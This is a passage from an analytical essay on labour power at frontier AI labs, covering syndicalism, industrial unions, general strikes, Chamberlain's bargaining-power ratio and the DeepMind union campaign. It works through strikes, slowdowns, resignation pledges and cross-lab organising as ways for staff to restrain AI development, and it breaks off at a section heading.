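# Industrial unions, the general strike and the leverage of AI lab engineers

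## What syndicalism, industrial unions and general strikes are

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. These frontier labs depend on specialists who are scarce and hard to replace. Could these specialists restrain what the labs build and sell by organising across the industry and, if necessary, striking? The question is current because staff at Google DeepMind's London office applied for union recognition through a legal process in November 2026. Recognition means that an employer accepts, voluntarily or under legal order, that a union bargains for a group of staff.

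Most of this vocabulary comes from arguments in the labour movement in the decades around 1900 about whom a union should admit, what it should aim for and how far it should rely on the state.

### Craft unions, industrial unions and syndicalism

A craft union organises workers in one occupation across employers. The carpenters and cigar makers of the early American Federation of Labor had craft unions, whose strength came from controlling a skill. If every qualified carpenter in a city belongs to the union, an employer in a dispute with it has nobody else to hire. An industrial union organises everyone who works in an industry, whatever their job. The United Auto Workers, which organised American car plants in the 1930s, enrolled both toolmakers and sweepers. A craft union of AI researchers would cover only the people who design training methods at all the labs, while an industrial union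 would also include the labs' security guards.

Syndicalism takes its name from *syndicat*, the French word for a union. The movement was strongest between the 1890s and the 1930s. Its members believed that unions should use strikes, rather than political parties, to win everyday demands and eventually to run industry. An ordinary industrial union such as the United Auto Workers wanted a contract with General Motors, whereas a syndicalist union would eventually have wanted to run the plants without the owners. The argument about AI labs relies on the syndicalists' method of forming one organisation across employers and occupations and withholding work, but it doesn't depend on their aim of running industry.

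Syndicalists called the method direct action, meaning pressure that workers apply themselves at work, without going through parliament or the courts. Strikes, slowdowns and refusals to do a particular task are all direct action. The London application is not, because it relies on a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that unions that fail to reach a voluntary agreement can ask the committee for recognition that the employer has to accept.

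### General strikes

A general strike is a strike across many industries at once, and its purpose can be economic, political or revolutionary. In an economic general strike, workers want better terms from employers, for themselves or for others. In May 1926, for example, the British Trades Union Congress called out railwaymen, printers and other workers for nine days to support coal miners who were resisting wage cuts. A political general strike is aimed at a government's policy, as in the French strike of 1995 against austerity. The sociologist Beverly Silver lists that strike in *Forces of Labor* (2003) among the signs of a popular backlash against globalisation. A revolutionary general strike is meant to bring down the government or the economic order. Spanish unions attempted this in August 1917, when they struck to replace the monarchy's government with a provisional one.

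Industrial and political strikes can be hard to tell apart. During Britain's 1926 general strike, union leaders insisted that theirs was an industrial dispute, but the government treated it as an attack on the constitution.

A strike at every frontier lab would still be a strike in one industry. It would become a general strike only if workers in other industries, such as dockers, teachers or nurses, joined in. It would also be hard to classify by purpose. If engineers stopped work until their employer dropped a military contract, they would be targeting their employer, as in an economic strike, but the demand would not be about their wages and the customer would be a government.

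### Petitions, slowdowns, strikes and resignations

Staff can try to change an employer's mind in several ways, which differ in what each side loses.

| Form of pressure | What staff withhold | Whether they can reverse it | Bargaining power left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | Nothing | There is nothing to reverse, though signatories cannot take back their names | About the same as before |
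| Slowdown | Part of their effort, often covertly | Yes, at any time | Mostly intact, unless managers find and dismiss the participants |
| Strike | All their work, for a time | Yes, by returning, if the employer has not filled the jobs | Greater if the stoppage hurt the employer, smaller if it did not |
| Mass resignation | All their future work | Rarely, and only if the employer rehires them | Very little over the old employer |

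A petition shows management how many employees support a demand. In July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026), union leaders delivered 4,500 signatures to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and three other executives, while more than 100 employees rallied outside the headquarters. That is a large number of signatures, but management knows it is a small part of a workforce of well over 100,000. A petition helps most when executives believe that the signatories would take further action.

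Strikes are costly for everyone, but they can be repeated. This is a large part of their value, because an employer who settles also averts the next strike. The main danger to strikers is being replaced. In some disputes, American employers can legally hire permanent replacements, who can keep the strikers' jobs after the strike ends. The degree of danger depends on whether suitable replacements exist.

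Slowdowns avoid that risk by staying hidden. *The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018) classes go-slows with sabotage as covert forms of industrial conflict, and notes that small groups sometimes start them spontaneously, without a union's direction. DeepMind's organisers have considered a similar tactic, the research strike. According to a *Guardian* report cited by the journalist Garrison Lovely in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, staff would hold back work that they expect to significantly improve a core product such as the Gemini model, but continue making minor updates so that nobody notices. The secrecy protects the participants but weakens their demand, because managers who see only a disappointing quarter have no reason to connect it with a military contract. The strikers would have to announce themselves at some point, and they would then face much the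 same risks as any other strikers.

Nearly all the leverage of a mass resignation lies in the threat. Once people have left, they have no more work to withhold, and if they left on principle, the remaining staff are on average less inclined to object. Those who leave can still speak publicly. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts, published the lifelong ban on criticism in its employment agreement, and that the company is now looking to amend it. That is a real concession on what staff may say, but it does not change the military contracts.

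### Who works at a lab and around it

Researchers devise new training methods and model designs, try them out on small models, and argue over what should go into the next large one. Other engineers run the training itself. They spread the computation over many thousands of chips for weeks or months, watch for faults, and restart from a saved copy when something breaks. Infrastructure staff look after the computing clusters and the systems that deliver finished models to customers. Evaluation staff measure what a new model can do and probe it for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour before release. (Job titles overlap, and one person may do two of these jobs in the same week.)

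Many more people do work the lab depends on without being on its payroll. Data labellers, mostly hired through outside firms, write and grade the example answers that models learn from. Contractors also supply testers, cleaners, cooks and guards. Electricians and technicians keep the data centres running, often as employees of a cloud company that rents computing power to the lab. Further up the supply chain, Nvidia designs many of the processors, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones.

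Strikes by these groups would affect the employer at very different speeds. If the researchers walked out, customers would notice nothing for months, because a trained model goes on answering questions without them, but the next model would be late or weaker. A walkout by the people who keep the service running could disrupt it within days, as soon as something failed that the remaining staff could not fix. A strike at chip factories could delay expansion at every lab at once without affecting existing data centres. Evaluation staff can delay a model by stopping work if the company will not release it without their results, but if the company releases it anyway, their strike has removed a safety check.

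### Better terms or limits on the product

Most accounts of unions in technology mix two aims. One is better pay, hours and job security for staff. The other is a limit on what the developer builds or to whom it sells. The Tech Workers Coalition, a grassroots group, pursues both. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) quotes the group's description of itself, which asks for better working conditions and "a real say" in how the technology affects the world. The Google petition about layoffs sought only the first aim. The question of whether staff could restrain the development of AI concerns the second. Pay is relevant to that question mainly because most strikes have been about pay, so most of the evidence on when strikes succeed comes from pay disputes.

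The gap between the aims is clear at DeepMind. Organisers there want a commitment against technology whose main purpose is to cause harm, an independent ethics body, and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds. Their unions' formal request is much narrower. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks staff to support collective bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays". Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that the company declined in May to bargain on those subjects. According to Steinhorn, management now argues that staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts or technologies they work on.

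A right to refuse falls between the two aims. Formally, it is a term of employment. It limits the product only if the project stalls because many people refuse or because those who refuse are hard to replace. If one engineer declines and a colleague takes over, the engineer has a clearer conscience, but the customer still gets the same system.

### Structural and associational power

Sociologists of labour have a standard distinction between two kinds of power that workers can bring to a dispute. *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright 2000) calls them associational power, which comes from forming collective organisations such as unions, parties and works councils, and structural power, which comes simply from workers' place in the economy. Workers can have either without the other. Wright gave two examples of structural power, a tight labour market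 and a strategic position in a key industry, and Silver made them separate categories. As *Workers' power under global capitalism* (Selwyn 2007) summarises them, marketplace bargaining power comes from tight labour markets, for example when workers have scarce skills, and workplace bargaining power comes from working where a local stoppage does damage far beyond the place where it happens.

Car plants are the standard example of workplace leverage. Selwyn explains that each workshop makes a component the next stage needs almost at once, so a small group that stops one component can halt the whole factory and then its suppliers. A review of Silver's book, published on the socialist site Revolutionary Socialism in the 21st Century, contrasts this with textile mills, where workers tended many similar machines in parallel. The review also cites the 1936–7 strikes at General Motors. Unemployment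 was high, the union was weak, and assembly work needed little skill, yet an occupation set off a wave of strikes because the strikers held critical points on the assembly line.

AI researchers are nearly the opposite of those car workers. They have great marketplace power. Lovely mentions billion-dollar pay packages, and Steinhorn writes that DeepMind worries so much about losing people that it has had no layoffs in years. Many researchers could also afford a long stoppage. Silver, as quoted by Schmalz and colleagues, counts the ability to leave the labour market and live on other income as part of marketplace power, and an engineer with valuable shares has more of that ability than any car worker did.

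Their workplace power is harder to judge. Liguori thinks it is considerable, and told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT "need continuous maintenance" and that the companies cannot afford strikes. This argument is most convincing for the infrastructure staff who do that maintenance. A strike by researchers would hurt a lab by delaying its work. A lab that falls three months behind its rivals may lose customers, but a company already selling a good model might well decide to wait out the strike.

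Lab staff mostly lack associational power. Steinhorn cites American government figures that put union membership at 3.7 per cent in computer and mathematical occupations, against 10 per cent across other industries. This matters more when staff want limits on products than when they want higher pay. Schmalz and colleagues observe that marketplace power works quietly and often one person at a time, because employees can change jobs without fear of unemployment and employers raise wages to avoid the cost of replacing them. A researcher can get a raise this way without speaking to a colleague. Individual job changes don't get a contract cancelled in the same way, because somebody has to state the demand and have the authority to call off the pressure once the company gives in.

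Wright's framework fits AI labs imperfectly. He acknowledged that it simplifies by considering only material interests and assuming that workers own no stock. Lab engineers often own a good deal of it, so a strike that hurts the company also hurts their savings. One of his conclusions may still be relevant. Employers lose at first as workers' organisations grow stronger, but beyond some threshold they begin to gain, partly because strong unions help them solve collective action problems they cannot solve alone. Wright had matters such as training and productivity in mind, but competing labs that would each prefer a slower race and dare not slow down first have the same kind of problem.

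Structural power can also move from one group of workers to another. Silver points out that mass production made the skills of most unionised craftsmen obsolete, and that observers early in the twentieth century were certain it would destroy the labour movement. Opinion reversed after assembly-line workers organised. If AI research is automated, researchers could likewise stop being scarce, and another group, perhaps data-centre technicians, could hold the stronger position.

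### Three positions

There are three broad views on what lab staff could do with these ideas. Lovely argues that staff already have real bargaining power and should use it before automation takes it away. He expects it to work on matters such as Pentagon contracts, but doubts it could turn the companies from their main goal of automating human work. A second view, closer to syndicalism, is that staff with scarce skills will keep using their power to get higher pay or to leave until one organisation unites workers in every lab and in all the jobs around the labs. Sceptics think strikes are the wrong tool for restraining AI, or a weak one, because a rival can take on the work that strikers refuse, whereas a law can bind all the companies at once.

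## The case for lab staff using their scarcity

Lovely's argument for using staff power begins with broken promises. According to Lovely, when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that no military would ever use the lab's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people at most tasks) the lab built. DeepMind's founders had turned down a Facebook offer worth twice as much to them because they did not think Mark Zuckerberg shared their concerns. The ethics board met once, in 2015. In 2017 the founders tried to break away from Google, but they stayed after it raised pay and share awards for them and their staff. In early 2025 Google dropped its policy against applications likely to cause harm, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful use".

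The founders were about as hard to replace as anyone in the field. But they used their scarcity only once, at the sale, and kept no way to penalize Google for breaking its word. Lovely wants staff to impose that penalty, or in his words "to make capitulation cost more than resistance". Open letters don't impose one. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against classified work, and the deal went through anyway.

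Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reaches a similar conclusion out of concern for human survival. In *Against SURA* (short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), Alexander (2026) argued against the idea that safety-minded employees must quit whether or not the race goes on without them. He would prefer a global pause on AI development, hopefully lasting decades. If governments never agree to one, he wants the leading labs that take the danger seriously to pause together for as long as their lead over the others lasts, and to spend that time on safety research. That requires those labs to be ahead, to have good safety teams, and to go through with the pause. A careful researcher who resigns weakens the safety team and leaves one fewer person inside the lab to insist on the pause.

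In November 2026 Alexander published a post titled "AI Company Employees Should Unionize". A union should appeal to anyone who accepts his case against quitting, since its members can object and keep their jobs. Liguori quit DeepMind after taking part in the union effort there, but she still thinks the people who stayed are in a strong position. She told Steinhorn that AI regulation cannot succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else does.

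### Why an employer would talk

Very few people can do the work. *Researchers United*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, recounts an accomplished AI technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The estimate is one person's guess, and the commentary accepts that the number has since grown. The comparison with other software companies is more useful. Thousands of outsiders could fill most roles at a company such as Airbnb, while a frontier lab often wants people with doctorates that take years to earn. DeepMind's organisers add that training new recruits may be nearly impossible, because the models change so fast that what recruits learn is out of date by the time they learn it.

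Lab staff are in a much better position than most programmers. According to Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), tech workers in general had enormous leverage a few years ago but have recently lost much of it, especially because of AI.

Scarce staff can also leave for a rival lab. In July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, a prominent researcher, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the labs as hiring from the same small pool, and notes that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who remain. A manager who refuses even to meet unhappy researchers therefore avoids a small effort but risks losing some of them, along with months of work that depended on a team staying together.

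So an employer has reason to talk even where no law requires it. DeepMind's conduct fits this fairly well. Google turned down voluntary recognition in May 2026 but offered talks through a conciliation body, and Steinhorn's sources describe management as "timid" about pushing hard against the union. Those sources are organisers, though, and Google knew that the unions could apply for compulsory recognition if talks failed, so the law may also have influenced its offer. A company that agrees to talk also doesn't have to agree to anything else.

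Being able to leave is also less useful to a researcher who wants to avoid classified military work than to one who wants a raise, because OpenAI, SpaceX, Microsoft and others accepted the same Pentagon terms as Google. The main exception is Anthropic, which refused to accept a similar deal without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons.

### Chamberlain's measure

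The American economist Neil Chamberlain proposed a way of thinking about bargaining power in the early 1950s that makes this more exact. One side's power is the other side's cost of refusing its terms, divided by the other side's cost of accepting them. For staff facing a lab:

bargaining power of staff = cost to the lab of refusing ÷ cost to the lab of accepting

The lab should accept a demand if the ratio is above 1, because refusing would harm it more than accepting, and hold out if the ratio is below 1. The ratio depends on the demand, so the same people can have more power to win one demand than another.

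Suppose some of the 1,000 research staff at a hypothetical lab stop work for a month. Each month of delay to the lab's next model would cost it $600 million in business lost to rivals, and the strike would have no other cost. If 5 per cent take part, their colleagues cover for them and the model slips by one day, which costs $20 million. If 60 per cent take part, the remaining 400 cannot keep the project moving and the model slips by the whole month, which costs $600 million.

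The strikers could ask for any of three things. A clause protecting staff who report safety problems to outsiders would cost the lab $10 million, mostly from legal work and occasional embarrassing disclosures. Cancelling a military contract would cost $300 million in lost profit. Pausing the training of the next model for six months would cost $3.6 billion because of the delay.

| Demand | Cost of accepting | Ratio if 5% strike | Ratio if 60% strike |
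|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing clause | $10 million | 2 | 60 |
| Cancelled contract | $300 million | 0.07 | 2 |
| Six-month pause in training | $3.6 billion | 0.006 | 0.17 |

A strike by fifty people is enough to win the whistleblowing clause. Winning the demand about the contract takes the larger strike, and neither strike can win the pause. This fits Lovely's expectation that staff could sway Pentagon contracts but not the companies' main goal.

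The first two rows depend heavily on the invented figures. A contract that could lead to much more government business might be worth $1 billion to the lab, and then even the larger strike would fail. The result for the pause depends less on those figures, because the strike and the pause both delay the lab's work. If every month of delay costs the lab the same amount, that amount cancels out, and the ratio is the delay the strike causes divided by the length of the pause. A one-month strike can win a pause of one month at most. Staff who wanted a six-month pause would have to be ready to strike for six months, by which time they would have imposed the pause themselves. Accepting a pause would cost the lab less if rival labs paused too, which is a large part of the case for organising across companies.

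The 5 per cent column assumes that the strikers are a random sample. If they were instead the fifty people who run the large training runs, they might delay the model by nearly the full month and could then get the contract cancelled. The Brookings commentary similarly argues that a few committed employees can influence development because building anything new takes many people. But managers know who those fifty are and can make each a private offer, much as Google did with DeepMind's founders in 2017.

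Managers also have to decide before they know whether a strike will happen. Suppose they see a one-in-three chance that 600 people will walk out. The expected cost of refusing is then $200 million, the ratio for the contract drops from 2 to 0.67, and they refuse. Staff can raise managers' estimate of that chance by showing their numbers in advance, for instance through a union ballot. The London organisers hope that more than half of DeepMind's 1,200 staff there will vote, with a majority in favour. That would take as few as 301 yes votes, a quarter of the office, and voting yes is far easier than giving up a month's pay.

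Chamberlain's measure also applies to the lab's power over its staff, which is what they lose by refusing the lab's terms divided by what they lose by accepting them. A researcher earning $1 million a year loses about $83,000 in a month on strike, and may also lose the job and some promised shares. Accepting means working on something they think is wrong, and how much that matters varies enormously from person to person. Both ratios can be above 1 at once. Each side would then do better to give way than to fight, and the measure does not show which will give way first.

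This arithmetic doesn't show that 60 per cent of researchers want the lab restrained. *Unions for AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that hard-to-replace staff could slow development whatever their employers wished. Several readers doubted that staff would want to. One thought they may want speed because they own shares or find the work exciting, and recalled that people had left Google for companies like OpenAI because they found Google too slow and cautious. The reply was that having to bargain with a union would make a company more cautious, even if union members were no more cautious than their managers. That seems too hopeful. Unions have a good record on dangers to their own members, but as a reader objected, workers take action much less often over harms to other people. The DeepMind campaign is some evidence that AI staff will do so over military use, but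 weaker evidence that they would vote to stop training a model.

### Stopping the research or stopping the service

The example covers only the cost of delaying the next model. Liguori's claim that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance concerns the service that customers already pay for.

A trained model is a fixed file of numbers. If nobody touches it for a month, its answers will be as good as before, though they won't reflect that month's news. The systems around it do need attention, because servers fail, traffic surges, attackers find holes, and users discover new ways past the safeguards. Software companies often stop changing their products for a week or two around holidays, and the products generally keep working, but the companies keep engineers on call throughout. So a chatbot can probably go for weeks without improvement. Nobody knows how long it would keep working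 with no one on call, and managers would try to prevent that situation by putting supervisors and contractors on the rota.

Liguori is therefore right about the on-call engineers but mostly wrong about the researchers. This matters for the London campaign because the London office does much of DeepMind's research and development. A strike there would probably delay the next Gemini model but leave the current one running.

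An outage costs money the same day, and everybody can see it. The loss from a research strike comes months later, when a rival's model looks better, and even then managers can argue about the cause. The $600 million in the example is a forecast, and executives who expect a smaller loss will hold out longer than the strikers expect. The strikers therefore have to convince executives of the size of the loss as well as stop work.

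A strike that causes an outage hurts customers who have no part in the dispute, and some of them will switch to a competitor for good. Researchers who want AI to go more slowly may have another reason to prefer a research strike, since the delay is part of what they want. A research strike does less for those who object to a military contract, because the Pentagon still has the model it bought.

### The employee whose red line is crossed

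All of this assumes that people act together. More often, one person has a personal limit. A researcher might join a lab because of its safety commitments and tell her manager that she will leave if the company drops them. If it drops them a year later, she can threaten to resign, but the lab can manage without her. She can let it pass and plan to leave next time, though her manager will take a second warning less seriously. Or she can leave and lose whatever influence she had.

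Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He had spent three years at the two companies researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), his resignation message drew more than 115 million views, and lawmakers began calling for regulation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that, unlike in earlier resignations of this kind, key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

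That is an extraordinary response to one engineer leaving, but it came from publicity and owed very little to the loss of his labour. Such publicity is hard to repeat, because the tenth researcher to resign with a similar message will get less attention than the first. Nor do any of these resignations force the lab to negotiate. Hubinger and the others who publicly agreed with Coxon kept working.

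Some people worried about AI safety have suggested a pledge to resign together. Staff would first agree on one text that lists the company's red lines, since a few hundred personal versions would be useless as a threat. Each person would sign in confidence with a third party, such as a law firm, which would tell the employer how many had signed but not who. If the company crossed one of the lines, the third party would announce it and everyone who had signed would leave. The pledge could also bind nobody until a minimum number of people, say 300, had signed. The first person to sign would then take almost no risk, because nothing would happen unless enough others followed. Callisto, an American non-profit, uses a related idea to help survivors of sexual assault, who record their attacker's name in encrypted form. The system acts only when two or more survivors have named the same person.

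If people believed it, such a pledge would be a far bigger threat than a month's strike. Suppose 600 of the invented lab's researchers left for good and the lab took nine months to rebuild the team. Refusing would cost the lab $5.4 billion, which is 1.5 times the cost of agreeing to the six-month pause, so even that demand would clear Chamberlain's threshold.

The first difficulty is wording the red line. Many researchers would sign "if the company starts racing", but no one could say on which day the company had crossed that line. A third party appointed to decide would face the same dispute. A precise condition, such as training a model above a certain size without outside testing, is easier to judge but also easier to get around. A management that wanted to carry on as before would look for gaps in the text, and could train a model just below the limit or define testing loosely. OpenAI's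 staff didn't have this problem when they threatened to leave en masse in November 2023, because they wanted their chief executive back and anyone could see whether he had returned.

Few people will give up millions of dollars in shares because a model behaved badly in a test, and managers know it, so they won't believe a pledge to resign over something that mild. A pledge to resign only over something much worse is easier to believe, but by the time the company has done it, a mass resignation may come too late to prevent the harm.

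Secrecy protects the people who sign from retaliation, but it also lets someone who changes their mind on the day stay in their job without anyone knowing they have broken a promise, and a court is unlikely to make them resign. Publishing the names once the pledge is triggered would help, but it would put some people off signing. Researchers on work visas have another reason to hesitate, because losing the job can mean leaving the country. American non-profit research organisations can sponsor skilled-worker visas outside the annual cap, so one of them could offer to hire these researchers, but it would need real jobs for perhaps dozens of expensive specialists in the same week.

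If the threat fails and staff carry out the pledge, the lab loses the 600 researchers who would have pressed it to pause and keeps the 400 who were willing to carry on. This is the outcome Alexander warns against, on a larger scale. Staff could pledge to strike instead, which would let them come back afterwards, but they would then be relying on a delay of one month rather than nine, and in the United States the lab might fill their jobs while they were out.

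## The case for organising the whole industry

Labour organisers and socialists founded the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW) in Chicago in June 1905 to replace the many craft unions of the American Federation of Labor with a single union. They thought that craft unions did the employers' work for them. "Union men scab upon union men," wrote the 26 signatories of the *Industrial Union Manifesto* (1905), which called the founding convention. (To scab is to work through a strike.)

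Eugene Debs, an IWW founder who had spent years organising railwaymen, described in *Craft Unionism* (1905) how railway companies made concessions to the locomotive engineers' union at the expense of worse-paid men in other jobs, then used the engineers to defeat those men when they struck. Separate contracts could also defeat a strike, even without favouritism. Debs imagined a barrel factory with 500 workers in which some departments have signed their own agreements. When another department strikes, the workers with agreements sympathise but feel bound to keep working, so the strike fails. Some of the defeated strikers are bitter enough to take other strikers' jobs next time. The remedy in the IWW's *Preamble to the Constitution of the Industrial Workers of the World* is for everyone in an industry to stop work whenever there is a strike or lockout in any department, and for other industries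 to join them if necessary.

A lab could divide its staff in the same way by giving a generous share award to the fifty people who run its largest training runs. They would then probably keep working through a strike by evaluation staff. Debs's example also shows why they might accept the award. The locomotive engineers did well by bargaining separately, as scarce workers often do when they want money.

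The manifesto's other main argument fits the labs badly because AI researchers' skills are still extremely valuable. The signatories believed that machines had made craft skills worthless, so dividing workers by craft no longer made sense. The case for organising AI researchers together with everyone else has to rest mainly on the limits of what workers with scarce skills can win at one company.

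### Pouget, Sorel and Luxemburg on the strike

Émile Pouget argued in *Direct Action*, a pamphlet from about 1907, that workers can influence their wages by acting together. He was answering economists who held that wages depend only on how plentiful workers are. On their theory, he wrote, a worker is like a sack of potatoes, cheap when plentiful and expensive when scarce. Pouget thought this was true only while workers were passive. By this reasoning, a researcher's million-dollar salary reflects a shortage, and it gives the researcher no say in what the lab does with the work.

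Pouget, a leading figure in France's main union confederation, also denied that syndicalists wanted all or nothing. He counted every partial gain as a small expropriation of the employer and as practice for a larger one, until the railway workers' union could run the trains itself. Lab staff could pursue partial gains without trying to take over the lab. They could start with a demand the lab could easily grant, such as protection for whistleblowers, and learn from that campaign who will stop work.

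Georges Sorel, a retired French government engineer, cared less about whether the general strike would ever take place than about how the idea affected people. In *Reflections on Violence* (1908) he called it a myth, meaning a set of images that moves people to act, rather than a forecast or a plan. He compared it to the early Christians' belief that Christ would soon return, which held their movement together even though the event did not come. A shared picture of staff at every lab stopping work on the same morning might likewise help organisers to recruit. It would do little in negotiations, because executives want to know how likely the strike is. It could also mislead staff. Sorel thought nobody could refute a myth, and an irrefutable belief is a poor basis for deciding whether to risk several years of unvested shares.

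Rosa Luxemburg had already attacked the idea that anybody could order a general strike. In *The Mass Strike* (1906), she criticised both the anarchists who wanted to call one and the German union leaders who wanted to rule one out. She mocked the view of the strike as a pocket knife that leaders keep folded until they need it. She drew her evidence from Russia, where the dismissal of a few men at the Putilov works in St Petersburg in January 1905 led within days to a strike of more than 100,000 people. Wage and political demands then reinforced each other across the empire, and many workers did not form unions until the strikes were under way.

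In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had no union, yet within days nearly all of them had joined a threat to leave, much as Luxemburg would have expected. Low union membership therefore doesn't rule out sudden mass action. But a spontaneous strike is hard to settle, and restraining several competing labs would take a good deal of planning.

### What a strike at one lab does for its rival

In the Chamberlain example, a month's delay costs a hypothetical lab $600 million in business lost to rivals. Suppose that lab, A, has one rival, B, of the same size. If researchers strike at only one lab, it loses $600 million to the other. If they strike at both, neither lab takes customers from the other, but each loses $100 million because some customers put off buying until better models arrive. The table shows how a one-month strike affects each lab's income and the date of the best available model.

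| | B's researchers work | B's researchers strike |
|---|---|---|
| A's researchers work | A: no change; B: no change; model on time | A: +$600 million; B: −$600 million; model on time |
| A's researchers strike | A: −$600 million; B: +$600 million; model on time | A: −$100 million; B: −$100 million; model a month late |

Researchers at lab A who want AI to go more slowly gain nothing by striking alone. They lose a month's pay and some of the value of their shares, and lab B's model still comes out on time. If B's researchers strike too, the same sacrifice delays both labs by a month. Each group therefore has a reason to strike only if it trusts the other to do so. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, and a joint ballot run by one union would help to solve it. But a researcher who cares mostly about A's share price does best if B strikes while A carries on, and a joint ballot won't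 remove that temptation.

Striking at both labs at once puts less pressure on each to agree, because each loses only $100 million a month by refusing. Cancelling a military contract would still cost a lab $300 million. The ratio of the cost of refusing to the cost of accepting therefore falls from 2 when one lab faces the strike to 0.33 when both do.

A union that covers both labs can do better by striking at one lab at a time. The United Auto Workers long bargained with American car makers in a similar way. It settled first with one target company, which feared losing sales to its rivals, and then sought the same terms from the others. Suppose the union stops work at A and asks for a six-month pause in training that takes effect only when B has also agreed to it. A joint pause would cost A $100 million a month, or $600 million in total, compared with $3.6 billion for pausing alone. The ratio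 now reaches 1 after a one-month strike and 1.5 after six weeks. Once A signs, its staff go back to work and the union calls B's staff out on strike.

This order of events also helps with the military contract. If staff at lab A get the contract cancelled while lab B is unorganised, the Pentagon can buy from B instead. A union that covers both labs can win the same clause at each.

Employers can cooperate too. From 1958 to 1978, American airlines had a mutual aid pact under which airlines that gained passengers from a competitor's strike passed the extra revenue to that competitor. If B handed its $600 million to A, the strike would cost A nothing. B may prefer to keep the money, and competition law might forbid the arrangement, but the union couldn't count on either.

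### Followers abroad

The example also leaves out every lab the union cannot reach. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run the models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

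If every American lab stopped improving its models and the followers kept up the leaders' former pace, they would draw level in about three months. More generally:

months until level = lead in months ÷ (followers' pace − leaders' pace during the strike)

A pace of 1 is the leaders' normal speed. If enough researchers stayed at work for the American labs to continue at half speed, a follower would take six months to catch up. It would also take six months if the labs stopped completely but the followers managed only half the leaders' normal pace, which is plausible for companies that learn partly from the leaders' published work and model outputs. Unreleased models that are better than the public ones would add to the lead. A reasonable guess is that a complete stoppage could last three to six months before a follower drew level.

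Many customers would switch before that day to a model that was one month behind and cheap to run, so the cost of a joint pause would rise from $100 million a month towards $600 million. This competition threatens the demand about military contracts much less, since the Pentagon is unlikely to replace an American supplier with Moonshot.

Alexander wanted the leading labs to spend their lead on safety research. A strike that included the safety researchers would use up the lead without getting that research done, so a union that shares his aim should exempt them.

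The IWW's founders would have answered that the union should also organise abroad, and their manifesto promised to admit members of foreign industrial unions freely. But Chinese law allows only unions that belong to a federation controlled by the Communist Party. International solidarity has also failed under both weaker and stronger pressure than that of an AI race. For example, European socialists had discussed a general strike against war but did not call one in 1914.

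### Veblen's soviet of technicians

The American economist Thorstein Veblen thought that technicians had far more power than they have in these examples. In *The Engineers and the Price System*, Veblen (1921) argued that modern industries depend on one another, so a fault in one quickly spreads. A steelworks needs coal, for example, and the mine needs railways. He thought only engineers understood the machinery well enough to keep production coordinated. A general strike of engineers, he wrote, would need far fewer than one person in a hundred to stop work to bring down the existing order. In his view, the owners mostly held production back to keep prices up. He mentioned estimates that engineers with a free hand could raise output to between 300 and 1,200 per cent of its level at the time.

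Veblen did not believe existing unions could replace the owners. He argued that the American Federation of Labor existed to bargain for its own members and had no idea how to run an industry. He called the IWW's members the "flotsam of industry" and thought they lacked the technical knowledge too. This was a serious objection because stopping production was easier than restarting it. People in an industrial country depend on its factories and railways from day to day, so a movement that couldn't restart them at once would cause a short period of hardship and then lose.

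Veblen's alternative was a soviet, or governing council, of technicians. It would be a small central body of experts in resources, transport and distribution, with local councils under it and economists to advise it. He would have kept anyone with business training out of responsible posts. The council would cancel all company shares and bonds, which would end what he called absentee ownership. To put the council in power, enough technicians would stop work to disable industry until they got their way. He thought they could disable it by themselves in a few weeks, but would then be "substantially helpless" to build anything unless the public tolerated them and workers in transport and the main industries actively supported them. Before any strike, they would therefore need a long public inquiry into how business wasted resources, and a common understanding with those workers.

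None of these conditions held in Veblen's time, and he repeatedly reassured readers that the owners were safe, "just yet". The engineers were contented employees who worked separately under their managers' orders. Older engineers thought like businessmen, and the younger ones mostly deferred to them. Manual workers had little contact with engineers or sympathy for them, and their unions competed over pay. The public admired successful owners, hoped to join them, and regarded technicians as cranks who needed a businessman's supervision.

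AI researchers are as few as Veblen's engineers and at least as hard to replace, but a halt in their work would not stop the railways. Their interests also differ. Veblen defined an absentee owner as anyone who owned part of a business and was not the only person working in it, so a lab engineer with shares is one, and the soviet would cancel their savings. He also expected engineers to resent owners for producing too little, whereas many of the lab staff who now want a strike think their employers are building too much, too fast. His argument about the need for allies carries over best, because a small group may be able to stop the work but needs other people's help to decide what happens next.

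### Guards, raters, electricians and chip workers

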